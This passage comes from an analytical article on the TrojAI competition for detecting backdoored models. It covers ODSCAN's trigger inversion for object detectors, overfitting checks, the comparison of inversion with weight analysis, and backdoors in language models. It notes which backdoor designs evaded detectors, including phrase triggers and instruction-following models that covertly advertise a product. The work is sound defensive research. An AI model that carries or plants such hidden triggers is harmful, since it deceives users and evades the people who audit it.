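Object detection required another redesign. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and labels it. A trigger can make the detector mislabel, move or delete a box, or add a false one. A search for the trigger has to consider which class of object the attack affects, what the trigger makes the detector output instead, and which of the many candidate boxes to change. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes.

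Purdue's answer was ODSCAN, which works in three phases:

1. It uses a few clean images to select the pairs of original and target classes that an attack is most likely to involve.
2. For each pair, it places a patch near the object and adjusts the patch to change all the candidate boxes at once. After a few steps, it keeps only the boxes whose score for the target class stands out, and it continues to narrow the selection as the search goes on.
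3. It judges the result by the patch's success rate and by the detector's confidence in the changed boxes.

The third phase uses both measures because the success rate alone is unreliable for object detectors. Patches for clean detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time, and patches recovered from backdoored ones often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time.

ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds per model. It averaged 0.94 accuracy on 594 TrojAI models, compared with 0.61 for image scanners the team adapted to the task. But ODSCAN also restricts the patch to a polygon, and TrojAI's patches were polygons. Its developers argue that attackers of object detectors will mostly use patches, since a sticker is easier to place in the real world than a filter over a whole scene. That argument supports searching for patches, but a real attacker could choose one with curved edges.

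### Did the detectors only learn the test?

The evaluators tested for overfitting in two ways. First, they took detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran them on the models from the other two rounds. Many did poorly on those models. For example, the detectors from a team called ARM-UCSD did well in the December round but poorly on the August and February models.

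The team that included Purdue got better at building detectors that worked across rounds. Its August detectors transferred slightly to the December models and poorly to the February ones. Some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. This is encouraging, but by February the team had seen the training models from all three rounds, so the result shows only that one detector could handle several known kinds of attack, which is easier than handling a new one.

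The evaluators also compared scores on the training, test and holdout models of the February round. The second, third and fourth submissions from Purdue's team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout models. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and the team passed the round. On training scores alone, the earlier submissions would have looked better than the fifth.

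Teams did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they do not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions. This matters because NIST's published results table showed only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy.

### Which backdoors escaped detection

The evaluators also examined how detection accuracy varied with the models' properties. They pooled the better detectors from each round, including those that did not use inversion, so the results reflect the difficulty of the task more than the weaknesses of any one method.

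Changing the network design or the original data set often made little difference, but the number of classes sometimes mattered. In the image round of September 2022, the detectors correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of models with more. Photo filters were easier to detect than local triggers in that round, although patch searches struggle with filters. This may be because the detectors came from six teams with different methods.

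In text models, phrase triggers were harder to detect than single-word triggers, as they were for PICCOLO. In the September 2021 question-answering round, detectors were right about 77% of the models with phrase triggers and 91% of those with single-word triggers. In January 2022, detectors were right about only 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of all other models. Most detectors can therefore miss one kind of backdoor even when the average ROC-AUC is about 0.9.

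The results are mixed on whether unreliable backdoors are harder to find. They might be, since a correct trigger would produce a weaker signal. In January 2022, detection accuracy was 90% for models that scored highest on inputs with the trigger and 72% for the rest. Results for object detection models were similar in August 2022 but reversed in February 2023, when accuracy was 91% for models with lower scores on such inputs and 72% for those with higher scores. The evaluators did not control these scores when they built the models, so other differences may explain both patterns.

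A detector's settings can affect its results too. The evaluators ran one detector for PDF models several hundred times while varying a single setting. Its results varied most for the models on which it was least accurate. If this holds for other detectors, a defender could repeat a scan with different settings and distrust a result that changes.

### Was inversion the most successful approach?

The main alternative in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model, as in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). It needs no assumptions about the trigger and applies to many kinds of model. But it usually requires training on a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, and it gives the defender no trigger to inspect or use to repair the model.

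Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. Purdue's object detection results support this best. In February 2023, Purdue's ROC-AUC was 21% higher than the second-best team's. Purdue also scored at least 0.90 in every round listed for it, across several years and tasks.

However, the inversion scores cover only 17 of about 25 detection rounds. Inversion mostly gave acceptable results in those 17, which exclude the later language-model round where every detector failed. They also include two rounds on agents that learn by trial and error in simple simulated worlds. SRI scored 1.00 in both, but the method it describes for them measures how strongly the agent's decisions respond to its observations and does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

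Other methods sometimes did as well as trigger inversion. In the September 2021 question-answering round, two detectors from ICSI, a team that worked on weight statistics, averaged 0.93, while Purdue's inversion scored 0.92. In the September 2022 image round, ICSI's detectors averaged 0.91 and SRI's inversion scored 0.86.

The test design also favoured inversion. Weight analysis works best when all the models started from the same original, because a backdoor then shows up as an unusual change, but the evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, partly to make the problem harder. Conditions may instead favour weight analysis when a defender checks a modified copy of a well-known public model. The claim for inversion is therefore only arguable, and it is strongest for Purdue's methods on object detectors. Reese and colleagues also suggest using weight analysis as a quick first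 check and inversion to confirm what it finds.

### Do language models make detection infeasible?

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract or conversational. Yet in 2025 and 2026, Li and colleagues recovered most of a planted three-token phrase from language models with up to four billion parameters.

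Both can be true because the defenders faced different problems. Li and colleagues' defender knew the model's task and every possible answer, and the trigger was a short, literal phrase. A defender who checks a general assistant may know neither the task nor the possible answers, and the trigger may be an idea rather than a particular phrase.

TrojAI's language-model rounds suggest that what a trigger does affects how easily it can be detected. In April 2024, two teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00. For the instruction-following models of the October round, the evaluators kept literal words and phrases as triggers but changed their effect. A triggered model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often in wording that had not appeared in its training. The detectors submitted for that round scored below 0.6, not far above guessing.

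The rounds also differed in which models they used and how many, among other things, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, detection fell sharply even though the triggers remained short strings, which suggests that the number of possible triggers was not the main obstacle. Without a fixed response, BAIT has no sequence to recover, and a search for the trigger has no target label.

Li and colleagues' discrete search was also slow, taking 23 hours on one of their smaller models. At that rate, scanning the 136 test models of the October round one after another would take about 130 days, and larger models would take longer.

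Calling the search "infeasible" is therefore fair when the defender knows nothing about the attacker's goal, but too strong when the language model has a fixed task. For example, a company that uses a model only to sort customer reviews can search for phrases that force each possible answer.
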